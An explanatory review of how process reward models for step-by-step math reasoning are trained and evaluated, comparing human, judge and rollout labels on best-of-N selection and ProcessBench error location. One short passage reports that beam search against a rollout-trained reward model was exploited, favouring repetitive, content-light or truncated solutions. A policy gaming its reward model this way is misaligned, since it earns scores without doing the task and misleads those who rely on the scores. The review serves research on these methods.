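# Correctness, rollout value or progress: what experiments show about targets for step rewards

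## What a step score can estimate and how it is tested

A process reward model is a language model that grades another language model's written reasoning one step at a time. Most work on these models is in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one but cannot easily check the argument that led to it.

Language models tend to get more problems right when they write out their working first. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. Asked how many cars are there now, the model writes that there were already 3 cars, that 2 more arrived and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering 5. Harder problems need longer solutions, which researchers split into steps, usually at the line breaks.

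The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The model that grades the solutions is called a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and learns from examples labeled only by whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step. People use both to choose among several attempts at a problem and to supply rewards for training a policy further. A PRM can also show where a solution went wrong.

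To produce a rollout, a language model takes a solution that has been cut off after some step and continues it to a final answer. This model, called the completer, may be the policy itself or another model.

The prediction target is fairly clear for an ORM but less clear for a PRM, because a step can be valid without being useful, and a solution that contains a mistake can still reach the right answer.

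### Three targets

Write x for the problem and s_1, s_2, …, s_T for the steps of a solution. The correctness target is a yes-or-no matter:

c_t = 1 if steps s_1 to s_t contain no error, and c_t = 0 if they do.

The definition covers everything up to step t, not just step t itself. Suppose a solution gives x = 2 where the correct value is x = 3, and the algebra after that is faultless. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, use this case to argue that the correctness of the later steps is open to dispute, because they follow from the earlier steps but belong to a wrong line of reasoning. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the dispute by labelling the prefix, which is the problem together with the first t steps. A flawed prefix stays flawed however it continues, so c_t can drop from 1 to 0 but never return to 1. The position of the first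 error therefore determines all the correctness labels of a solution. This convention suits reasoning that runs straight from start to finish, but a solution in which the model corrects its own error needs a further rule.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect, or one that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on whether the solver can still reach the correct solution without undoing the step, which makes it close to the next target.

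The rollout value is a probability:

Q_t = Pr(the final answer is right | x, s_1, …, s_t), where the completer writes everything after s_t.

Q_0 is then the completer's chance of solving the problem from scratch. Q_t can't be observed directly, so the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to sample N rollouts from the prefix and count the number K that reach the right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that K/N is only an estimate, and that a second batch of rollouts from the same prefix could well give a different K. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way of labelling steps without human annotators, defines two labels from the count. The success-rate label, usually called "soft", is K/N. The any-success label, usually called "hard", is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

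Unlike c_t, Q_t depends on the completer that finishes the solution. A flawed prefix may have a high value if a strong completer can repair the mistake, and a correct prefix may have a low value if the completer is weak. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a PRM, which in its usage judges the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success.

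The progress target is the change in rollout value that a step brings about:

A_t = Q_t − Q_(t−1).

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of the step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure it with rollouts from a model other than the policy. They object to using the plain value Q_t because it depends on both how good the step is and how promising the position was before it. A step that achieves nothing in a strong position gets a high value but zero progress. *Rewarding Progress* still keeps the value in the reward and adds progress to it. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares a newer method with both the plain value and this combined reward.

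A little algebra shows where progress can make a difference. Over a whole solution the intermediate values cancel:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T = Q_T − Q_0.

Q_0 is the same for every attempt at a given problem if the completer is the same, and Q_T is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ranking complete solutions by the sum of their steps' exact progress would therefore be the same as ranking them by final answer. Progress matters for dividing credit among the steps and for decisions made before the solution is complete.

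The choice of target reflects a disagreement about what step scores are for. Setlur and colleagues hold that they exist to produce more correct final answers, and that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. On that view, a score should not punish every such step. Jia and colleagues want the score to locate the error, and they object to rollouts because a step's score then reflects what comes after the step. Both positions are reasonable given their aims, so it matters which aim a comparison measured.

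Researchers also disagree about what "PRM" means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model of step correctness, but notes that others define PRMs as value functions. For comparing targets, it is convenient to use the term broadly, for any model that scores each step.

### How the labels set the target

The same network can learn correctness or rollout value. In a common design a marker follows each step, and at each marker the PRM puts out a number p_t between 0 and 1, having read the problem and the steps so far but nothing later. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss,

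−y_t log p_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t),

where y_t is the label. Averaged over many examples, this loss is lowest when p_t equals the mean label for prefixes of that kind. Correctness labels therefore teach the PRM to estimate the probability that no error has occurred yet, and success-rate labels teach it to estimate Q_t. With any-success labels, what it learns is the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − Q_t)^N. For a prefix from which the completer succeeds one time in four, and with N = 8, that chance is 0.90. The any-success label is thus a lenient one, and it grows more lenient the more rollouts one samples.

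Progress ranges from −1 to 1, so a model needs to either output values in that range or subtract one value estimate from the next.

An ORM is closer to this family than its definition suggests. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM by giving every step of a solution the final-answer label. The model's score partway through a solution therefore estimates Q_t with the policy as completer, because the rest of the original solution serves as a single rollout.

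Correctness labels come from people or from a judge. The best-known human set is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains 800,000 labels on steps in a language model's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers rated each step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for a step that is not incorrect but does not advance the solution. In the second phase, they stopped at the first error.

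One of the labelled solutions tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Its first two steps only announce a plan, and they got 0. The third step got −1. It factors 200,000 as 2^9 · 5^4, which equals 320,000. The solution's final answer is 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000. The middle rating, 0, means something like a lack of progress, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no correctness label has to decide whether 0 counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues count it as correct when they train on the set.

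A judge is a language model prompted to check the steps. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Using a judge is far cheaper than paying people with mathematical training, but any errors the judge misses will also be missing from the labels.

Rollout labels can be produced without judging any step directly, but they require a known final answer and a lot of computation. For example, running eight rollouts from each of ten steps takes eighty completions for one solution. Progress labels come from the same rollouts, by subtracting the estimated value before a step from the estimated value after it.

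*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides methods of making training data into human, automated and semi-automated. This division is sensible for comparing costs but less helpful for comparing targets, because a judge and a human annotator try to estimate the same thing, while rollouts, though automated like a judge, estimate something else. A correctness target also doesn't strictly require step labels. Jia and colleagues train on final answers alone, assuming that a solution is as good as its worst prefix, and Gadetsky and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model assigns to marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

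### One solution, four sets of labels

An invented example shows how far the labels can diverge. The problem is to find the largest x for which x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. The right answer is 3. The completer tries the problem eight times from scratch and gets it right four times, so the estimate of Q_0 is 4/8. The policy then writes a solution in four steps:

1. It restates the problem.
2. It puts u = x², which turns the equation into u² − 13u + 36 = 0.
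3. It works out the discriminant, the quantity under the root in the quadratic formula, as 169 − 144 = 35. The difference is really 25.
4. It puts 35 into the formula, gets u = (13 ± √35)/2, and gives the largest x as about 3.08.

After each step the completer again produces eight rollouts.

| Point in the solution | Correctness c_t | Any-success label | Success-rate label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
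| Before any step | – | – | 4/8 | – |
| Step 1: restatement | 1 | 1 | 4/8 | 0 |
| Step 2: good substitution | 1 | 1 | 7/8 | +3/8 |
| Step 3: arithmetic slip | 0 | 1 | 2/8 | −5/8 |
| Step 4: builds on the slip | 0 | 0 | 0/8 | −2/8 |

The correctness label puts the first error at step 3. The any-success label puts it at step 4 because the completer corrected the bad subtraction in two of the eight rollouts from step 3. Progress also falls most at step 3, but it gives step 1 a score of zero even though that step is correct.

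Using the success-rate label to find errors requires choosing a threshold. If values below 0.5 count as errors, the first error is at step 3. If values below 0.6 count, the first error is at step 1, where the policy only copied the question. The value there is low because the problem is hard for this completer, not because the step is wrong.

Step 4 contains the final answer, so the completer has nothing left to repair and the count can only be 0 or 8. A rollout label at the last step is therefore the same as an outcome label.

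Eight rollouts is also a small sample. If the true chance of success after step 3 is one in four, all eight rollouts fail about one time in ten, and the any-success label then identifies the right step by luck. Progress is noisier than value because it is the difference of two estimates. If the true value is 1/2 both before and after step 1, the measured progress has a standard deviation of 1/4, so a harmless restatement could easily appear to gain or lose two eighths.

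### Two tests

Researchers mostly judge a PRM by best-of-N selection or by error location. In best-of-N selection, the PRM picks one of N solutions, and researchers check only whether that solution's final answer is right. Error location tests only whether the PRM finds the first wrong step or recognises that there is none.

Best-of-N goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), where the scoring model was an ORM. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score and checks its answer. A PRM produces several scores per solution, so the experimenter needs a rule for combining them, which can be the last score, the minimum or the product. Peiyi Wang and colleagues use the minimum, and Zhang and colleagues use the product. The rule can change which solution is selected. Ten steps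 at 0.95 each have a minimum of 0.95 and a product of 0.60, while three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a minimum of 0.8 and a product of 0.65, so the minimum favours the ten-step solution and the product favours the three-step one.

The accuracy of best-of-N means little without something to compare it to. The usual baseline is the majority vote, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed under the name of self-consistency and which needs no reward model. If a_i is the final answer of solution i, the vote selects

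the answer a with the largest Σ_i 1(a_i = a),

where 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The idea is that wrong solutions tend to scatter over different answers while right ones agree. A weighted vote brings the reward model back in by counting each solution in proportion to its score r_i:

the answer a with the largest Σ_i 1(a_i = a) · r_i.

Both kinds of vote presuppose final answers that a program can match with one another, which suits numbers better than proofs.

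No method of choosing among N solutions can score higher than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a way to estimate pass@N with less variance. It involves drawing n solutions, where n is at least N, counting the c right ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, N)/C(n, N), where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N solutions from n.

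These measures can disagree on a single problem. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the equation above. Three end with the right answer, 3, and have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Four end with 9, because the policy did not take the square root, and have scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. One ends with 2 and has a score of 0.95. The majority vote selects 9, and best-of-8 selects 2. The weighted vote selects 3, by a total of 2.2 to 1.6 for 9, and pass@8 counts the problem as solved.

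The standard benchmark for locating errors is ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues), in which human experts have marked the earliest error in each solution or recorded that there is none. The model being tested must give the same answer. To get an answer from PRM scores, the experimenter sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. If no step does, the answer is "no error". For PRMs without a natural threshold, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold that works best on the easiest part of the benchmark.

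They compute accuracy separately on flawed and on sound solutions and combine the two by their harmonic mean, which they call F1:

F1 = 2 · a_flawed · a_sound / (a_flawed + a_sound).

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, although elsewhere in machine learning it usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A PRM that finds the right step in 40% of flawed solutions and correctly finds no error in 90% of sound ones gets 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / 1.3, or 55.4%, while the ordinary average would be 65%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays near the weaker of the two figures. A PRM that never reported an error would be right about every sound solution and no flawed one, which would give it an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of zero. F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so in the four-step example a PRM that named step 4 would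 score no better than one that found no error.

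## Human and rollout labels compared by picking answers, 2023 and 2024

Before ProcessBench was released in December 2024, researchers judged PRMs almost entirely by whether they picked solutions with correct final answers. Rollout labels became the usual substitute for human labels because PRMs trained on them did well on that test.

### Human step labels against outcome labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gave the first strong evidence that step labels are worth having. The OpenAI team collected PRM800K for this study. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4 on its human labels to make a PRM and another on final-answer checks to make an ORM. Both models then chose among solutions written by a third copy. The test used 500 MATH problems kept out of training, which most later studies also use under the name MATH500.

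Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems when given 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. The scoring rule made little difference, with 78.2% for the product of the step scores and 77.6% for the minimum.

The two reward models were trained on very different data, though. The ORM's training set held 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, in total an order of magnitude more than the 75,000 in PRM800K. For PRM800K, the researchers mostly sent labellers solutions that the latest version of the PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only about 14% of PRM800K's solutions end in a right answer.

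Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, in which the large PRM stood in for the human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error;
- one verdict per solution from the large PRM, positive only if it accepted every step;
- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer.

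When the small models chose among 500 solutions, step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, and the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions gave better results than final-answer checks. This comparison is more informative than the headline result because the step labels and the verdicts agree on which solutions are flawed, so the gap between them comes from the step labels also marking where the error is. Final-answer checks do worst because they count solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning as correct.

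Lightman and colleagues explain the value of locating errors in terms of credit assignment. A model that learns only that a solution failed must infer which step was wrong. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error, so the model learns little from another label that only marks a solution as failed.

Uesato and colleagues had found no such gap on grade-school problems, where step labels and outcome labels led to similar final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data, since in their own curves a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. But *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports similar performance for PRMs and ORMs on PRM800K itself. It also found that an ORM's judgements on MATH agreed better with a PRM's than with the final-answer labels the ORM had trained on. Perhaps a network can predict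 a wrong answer more easily by recognising bad steps than by solving the problem, in which case an ORM learns some of what a PRM learns without step labels.

### Math-Shepherd

None of these experiments used rollout labels. To make such labels, Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of several small language models and removed duplicates. They then had LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, write eight completions from each step, and used these to set the step's any-success label. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and about 270,000 for MATH.

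The resulting PRM, also called Math-Shepherd, chose among 256 solutions per problem, scoring each by its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems answered correctly for three policies. Each policy's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

| Policy | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
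| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The ORM and the PRM started from the same base model and learned from the same pool of solutions, so this is a fairly clean comparison of rollout labels with outcome labels. Rollout labels gave better results with every policy. The usually cited result, 44.5 against 40.4, shows the largest of the three gaps; the other two are 2.3 and 1.7 points. On GSM8K the PRM led by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

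Peiyi Wang and colleagues also used the PRM to train policies by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while PPO with the ORM's single reward raised it to 81.8%. Setlur and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%, especially in reinforcement learning, "raising serious doubts over their utility".

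Math-Shepherd's most important claim for the choice of target was that its labels also beat PRM800K's. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on each set and used each to choose among LLaMA2-70B's solutions to MATH problems, and the rollout-trained model did better. They attributed this to PRM800K's solutions, which GPT-4 had written and which differ from those of the open models they were testing, and to the size of their own set, which was four times as large. They added that the mismatch between solutions might have invalidated PRM800K for their purposes. They did not conclude that rollouts label steps more accurately than people do, and left a full comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

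### OmegaPRM

Running eight rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs less compute because it looks for the first error by binary search.

Suppose a solution with a wrong final answer is split into 16 pieces, and the first error is in piece 11. Brute force runs eight rollouts from the end of every piece, or 128 in all. OmegaPRM uses binary search, starting with eight rollouts from the end of piece 8. At least one succeeds, so it treats the first eight pieces as correct and searches pieces 9 to 16. Every rollout from the end of piece 12 fails, which narrows the search to pieces 9 to 12. A rollout from the end of piece 10 succeeds, and every rollout from the end of piece 11 fails, so the search locates the error in piece 11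 after four batches, or 32 rollouts. For M pieces and k rollouts per batch, the number of rollouts grows as k · log₂ M instead of k · M.

The search depends on every batch of rollouts giving the correct result. If the completer has a 10% chance of success from a correct midpoint, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. The search then continues in the wrong half and never returns to the other. Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too hard or too easy for the policy, which makes such mistakes rarer.

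The second saving comes from reusing rollouts. Each rollout is a complete attempt at the problem, and many are wrong. OmegaPRM stores the prefixes it has tested as nodes in a tree, along with the rollouts from each. It can later search a wrong rollout for its first error without sampling a new solution or retesting the shared prefix.

To decide which rollout to search next, the algorithm gives each one a priority:

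priority = 0.5^(1 − v) · 0.9^(ℓ/500),

where v is the share of successful rollouts from the same prefix and ℓ is the rollout's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A wrong rollout of 250 tokens gets a priority of 0.87 if seven of the eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. The idea resembles Lightman and colleagues' preference for convincing wrong answers: a policy that usually succeeds from some point but failed this time has probably made an avoidable mistake. A further term favours prefixes that the search has seldom visited.

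Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way, 75 times as many as the 200,000 that brute force produced with the same computation. With 16 pieces, binary search accounts for a factor of only about four, so most of the improvement presumably comes from the tree. They trained their PRM on a random 1.5 million of the labels, expressed as success rates, the form that had done best in their comparison of training objectives.

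They then compared PRMs trained on different label sets. With each PRM, they took a vote over 64 solutions, weighting each solution by the product of its step scores. The solutions came from two Google models, a Gemini Pro fine-tuned on mathematics and the smaller open model Gemma 2 27B.

| Labels used to train the PRM | MATH500, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
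|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |
| Math-Shepherd, public data | 67.2 | 92.7 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| Math-Shepherd method, brute-force rollouts with Gemini | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |

OmegaPRM scores highest in every column, but its margins over PRM800K are small. On MATH500 they are 1.8 points with Gemini Pro and 1.0 with Gemma 2, or about nine and five problems out of 500, few enough for sampling error to matter. Gemini Pro's rise from 51% to 69.4%, highlighted in the paper's summary, comes mostly from voting, since a plain majority vote already reaches 67.2%.

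A weighted vote is also a lenient test, because a reward model that gave every solution the same score would match the plain vote exactly. The two Math-Shepherd rows therefore show no net benefit from the PRM on MATH500 with Gemini Pro. Luo and colleagues observed that most of the PRMs beat the plain vote when there were few solutions, but all except OmegaPRM fell back towards its accuracy as the number of solutions grew.

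Gemini wrote the solutions used for the brute-force row, so the mismatch that Peiyi Wang and colleagues blamed for PRM800K's poor results should have hurt PRM800K here but not the brute-force labels. Yet PRM800K did better than the brute-force labels in all four columns. It also matched or beat Math-Shepherd's public data in every column except Gemma 2 on MATH500, where it trailed by 0.2 points. In this table alone, OmegaPRM ranks first, human labels second and ordinary rollout labels third, which hardly supports a general preference for rollouts.

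### Why Snell and colleagues gave up PRM800K

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use extra computation while a model is answering. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K to guide the search for solutions, but found the data "largely ineffective". Even plain best-of-N selected wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of their own policy, a version of Google's PaLM 2.

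Snell and colleagues used rollouts because they suspected a mismatch and because paying people to label PaLM 2's solutions was expensive. The policy wrote 16 solutions per question and then 16 completions from each step, and the PRM learned to predict how often the completions from each step succeeded. Snell and colleagues had no human labels on PaLM 2's solutions to compare with the rollout labels, and they give no accuracy figure for the PRM they discarded.

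Their new PRM consistently beat an ORM trained from the same base model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Oddly, it did best when they scored each solution by its last step alone. At the last step a rollout label is an outcome label, so they were using the PRM as an ORM. They suggest that training on every step mainly gave the network a better internal representation of solutions. If so, a rollout-trained PRM may be good at picking answers even if its intermediate scores are not much help in finding errors.

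The rollout-trained PRM could also be exploited. Snell and colleagues tried beam search, which scores partial solutions and extends only the most promising. It beat best-of-N with few attempts per problem but often did worse with many. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

### Whether the labels made the difference

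Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both beat PRM800K, and Snell and colleagues abandoned it. But the training sets differed in much more than the kind of label, so these studies don't show that rollout values are a better target than human judgements of correctness.

| Training set | Who wrote the solutions | Label | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | GPT-4 | Human judgement of each step | 75,000 solutions, 800,000 labels |
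| Math-Shepherd | Small open models | Any success in 8 rollouts | About 440,000 solutions |
| OmegaPRM | Gemini Pro | Success rate over 8 rollouts | 1.5 million labels |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Success rate over 16 rollouts | 16 solutions per question |

All of these comparisons use PRM800K for their human labels, so they test only one dataset, built from one company's model and weighted heavily towards wrong answers that the company's PRM had scored highly. Human labels on solutions from LLaMA2, Gemini or PaLM 2 might have done better or worse, but nobody had collected any.

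There is good evidence that the source of the solutions itself affects how well a PRM chooses among them. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by PPO, then used the original PRM to choose among the improved policy's solutions to MATH500. Before the training, the PRM had scored 37.3% and the majority vote 35.1%. Afterwards, the PRM scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Snell and colleagues found something similar with a version of PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise its own answers. Their PRM, trained on unrevised solutions, chose worse among the revised ones than an ORM trained on them. Both PRMs learned from rollout labels and still did poorly on unfamiliar solutions, so a similar failure by a PRM trained on PRM800K is weak evidence against human labels as such.

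The effect of dataset size is harder to judge. Math-Shepherd's MATH portion has 3.6 times as many solutions as PRM800K, which fits the paper's "four times". But Lightman and colleagues estimated, in their experiment with small models, that choosing convincing wrong answers made each labelled solution as useful as about 2.6 random ones. If that held here, PRM800K would be equivalent to about 195,000 random solutions, and most of the difference in size would disappear. It may well not hold, because the solutions were chosen to mislead a PRM that was scoring GPT-4's work. OmegaPRM had nearly twice as many labels as PRM800K and several times as many as brute force yields for the same computation, so its lead could come from quantity as easily as from better labels.

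The studies also used different base models, and *Beyond the First Error* (2025) suggests how much that can matter. It tested the public Math-Shepherd model and another PRM fine-tuned on the Math-Shepherd data. The public model tended to reject correct steps, while the other tended to accept wrong ones. Since the labels were the same, something else must have caused these opposite errors, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

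Best-of-N checks only final answers, which rollout labels predict and human labels do not. Even in a perfectly controlled comparison, a win for rollout labels would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence that they are better for finding mistakes.

None of the studies measured how well PRMs located errors in an independent set of human-marked solutions. Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked 160 of their step labels by hand, but this tested the labels, not the PRM. Few suitable solutions were available. According to Zheng and colleagues, PRM800K contained only 90 suitable test solutions, because its second phase cut solutions off at the first error. ProcessBench provided 3,400, written by twelve models.

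On the new benchmark, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on the human labels in PRM800K located errors better than the existing open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports an average F1 of only 31.5% for the public Math-Shepherd model on this benchmark. The PRMs in these comparisons had different base models. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by training PRMs from a single base model on human, judge or rollout labels. Human labels were clearly best for locating errors, although they covered the fewest solutions, while rollout labels were still slightly ahead in best-of-8.

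## Human, judge and rollout labels compared on the same base model

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran this comparison after getting poor results from their own rollout labels. They had collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen's mathematical models, and run eight rollouts from every step. They trained one PRM on whether any rollout from a step succeeded and another on the fraction that succeeded. Both reached an F1 of 40.2% on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset reached 56.5%. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote when choosing among eight solutions.

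### Four training sets

The team then trained four PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already tuned to solve mathematical problems. In each copy they replaced the output layer, which predicts the next token, with two small layers that produce a score. The training sets were:

- the public Math-Shepherd data, with rollout labels from LLemma-7B;
- 860,000 solutions by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models, with rollout labels from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models;
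- the same 860,000 solutions, with labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct;
- PRM800K, with its human labels, after removing overlaps with the test problems.

The judge's prompt contained the problem, the solution divided into paragraphs, and instructions to check each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error.

For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and each PRM scored a solution by multiplying its step scores. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems and include science questions. The last column gives the average F1 over the four ProcessBench subsets.

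| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, on the same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| None (majority vote) | – | 66.2 | – |

The two tests differ greatly in how far they separate the models: best-of-8 accuracy spans 1.6 points, and F1 spans 27.6.

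The best-of-8 results give little reason to prefer any of the labels. Selecting solutions with any of the four PRMs was less accurate than majority voting, although at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 74.7% of problems. Qwen's rollout labels lead human labels by 1.0 point, mostly because of Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9% and human labels scored 37.1%. That is a difference of 13 problems on a benchmark with only 272. Over the other six benchmarks, the lead is 0.4 points.

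Zhang and colleagues also compared the Math-Shepherd and PRM800K models under other conditions. When a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, the two models averaged 69.5% and 69.4%, respectively, and majority vote averaged 70.2%. With 64 solutions per problem instead of eight, on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, they averaged 54.9% and 55.2%, and majority vote averaged 56.3%. The choice of scoring rule can also change which of the two models scores higher.

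### Easy and hard problems

The error-location results vary much more with problem difficulty. ProcessBench contains 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
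| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

On GSM8K, the model trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored 5.8 points higher than the one trained on human labels and 13.1 points higher than the one trained on judge labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored 24.5 points lower than the human-label model. The overall average gives GSM8K the same weight as each of the larger subsets, which favours the rollout labels. Without GSM8K, the averages are 28.8% for rollout labels, 41.7% for judge labels and 52.5% for human labels. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so the human-label model's lead on the two olympiad subsets also shows that it generalised well to unfamiliar problems.

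A likely reason for this pattern is that rollout labels are more accurate on easy problems. A good completer almost always reaches the answer from a correct step in a grade-school problem, so eight failures are strong evidence of a mistake. On an olympiad problem, all eight rollouts may well fail from a correct step, which is then labeled wrong.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured such mistakes on ProcessBench, where the position of the first error is known. Four open models labeled the solutions using eight rollouts per step. Each model also attempted each problem 16 times, to estimate how often it could solve the problem from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early came mainly from problems the model seldom solved, and correct labels came mainly from problems it usually solved. The stronger models also placed errors too late on problems they usually solved, because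 they could repair a mistake and still reach the answer.

This explains the labels better than the PRMs' scores, because a PRM runs no rollouts when it scores a solution. A PRM trained on such labels has presumably learned to give low scores to solutions to problems that look hard.

On OlympiadBench, the two rollout-trained PRMs failed in opposite ways. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data passed nearly everything, accepting 93.8% of correct solutions but locating the error in only 7.4% of flawed ones. The one trained on Qwen's rollout labels located 12.7% of errors but raised false alarms on most correct solutions, accepting only 41.3%. The judge-labelled model located 24.7% of errors and accepted 97.1% of correct solutions, and the human-labelled model located 35.7% and accepted 87.3%.

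One would expect rollout labels to cause false alarms on hard problems. It is harder to explain why the Math-Shepherd model was lenient, because its completer, LLemma-7B, was weaker and should have marked more correct steps as wrong. Perhaps the small models that wrote the Math-Shepherd solutions made cruder mistakes than the models in ProcessBench, so the PRM learned to recognise only crude ones. The base model matters too. The public Math-Shepherd PRM, which has a different base, located 15.0% of the errors on OlympiadBench and accepted 71.1% of the sound solutions.

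### How much of the difference comes from the labels

Only the comparison between rollout and judge labels on Qwen's 860,000 solutions uses the same problems and solutions for both kinds of label. In that comparison, judge labels lead by 6.4 points in F1, or 12.8 points without GSM8K, and rollout labels lead by 0.6 points in best-of-8.

Math-Shepherd and Qwen's data both use rollout labels, but they differ in their problems, solutions, completer and number of examples. Switching from Math-Shepherd to Qwen's data raises F1 by 11.2 points and best-of-8 accuracy by 1.6, both more than the corresponding effect of changing the labels. So most of the 27.6-point spread in F1 comes from comparisons where the datasets differ in more than their labels.

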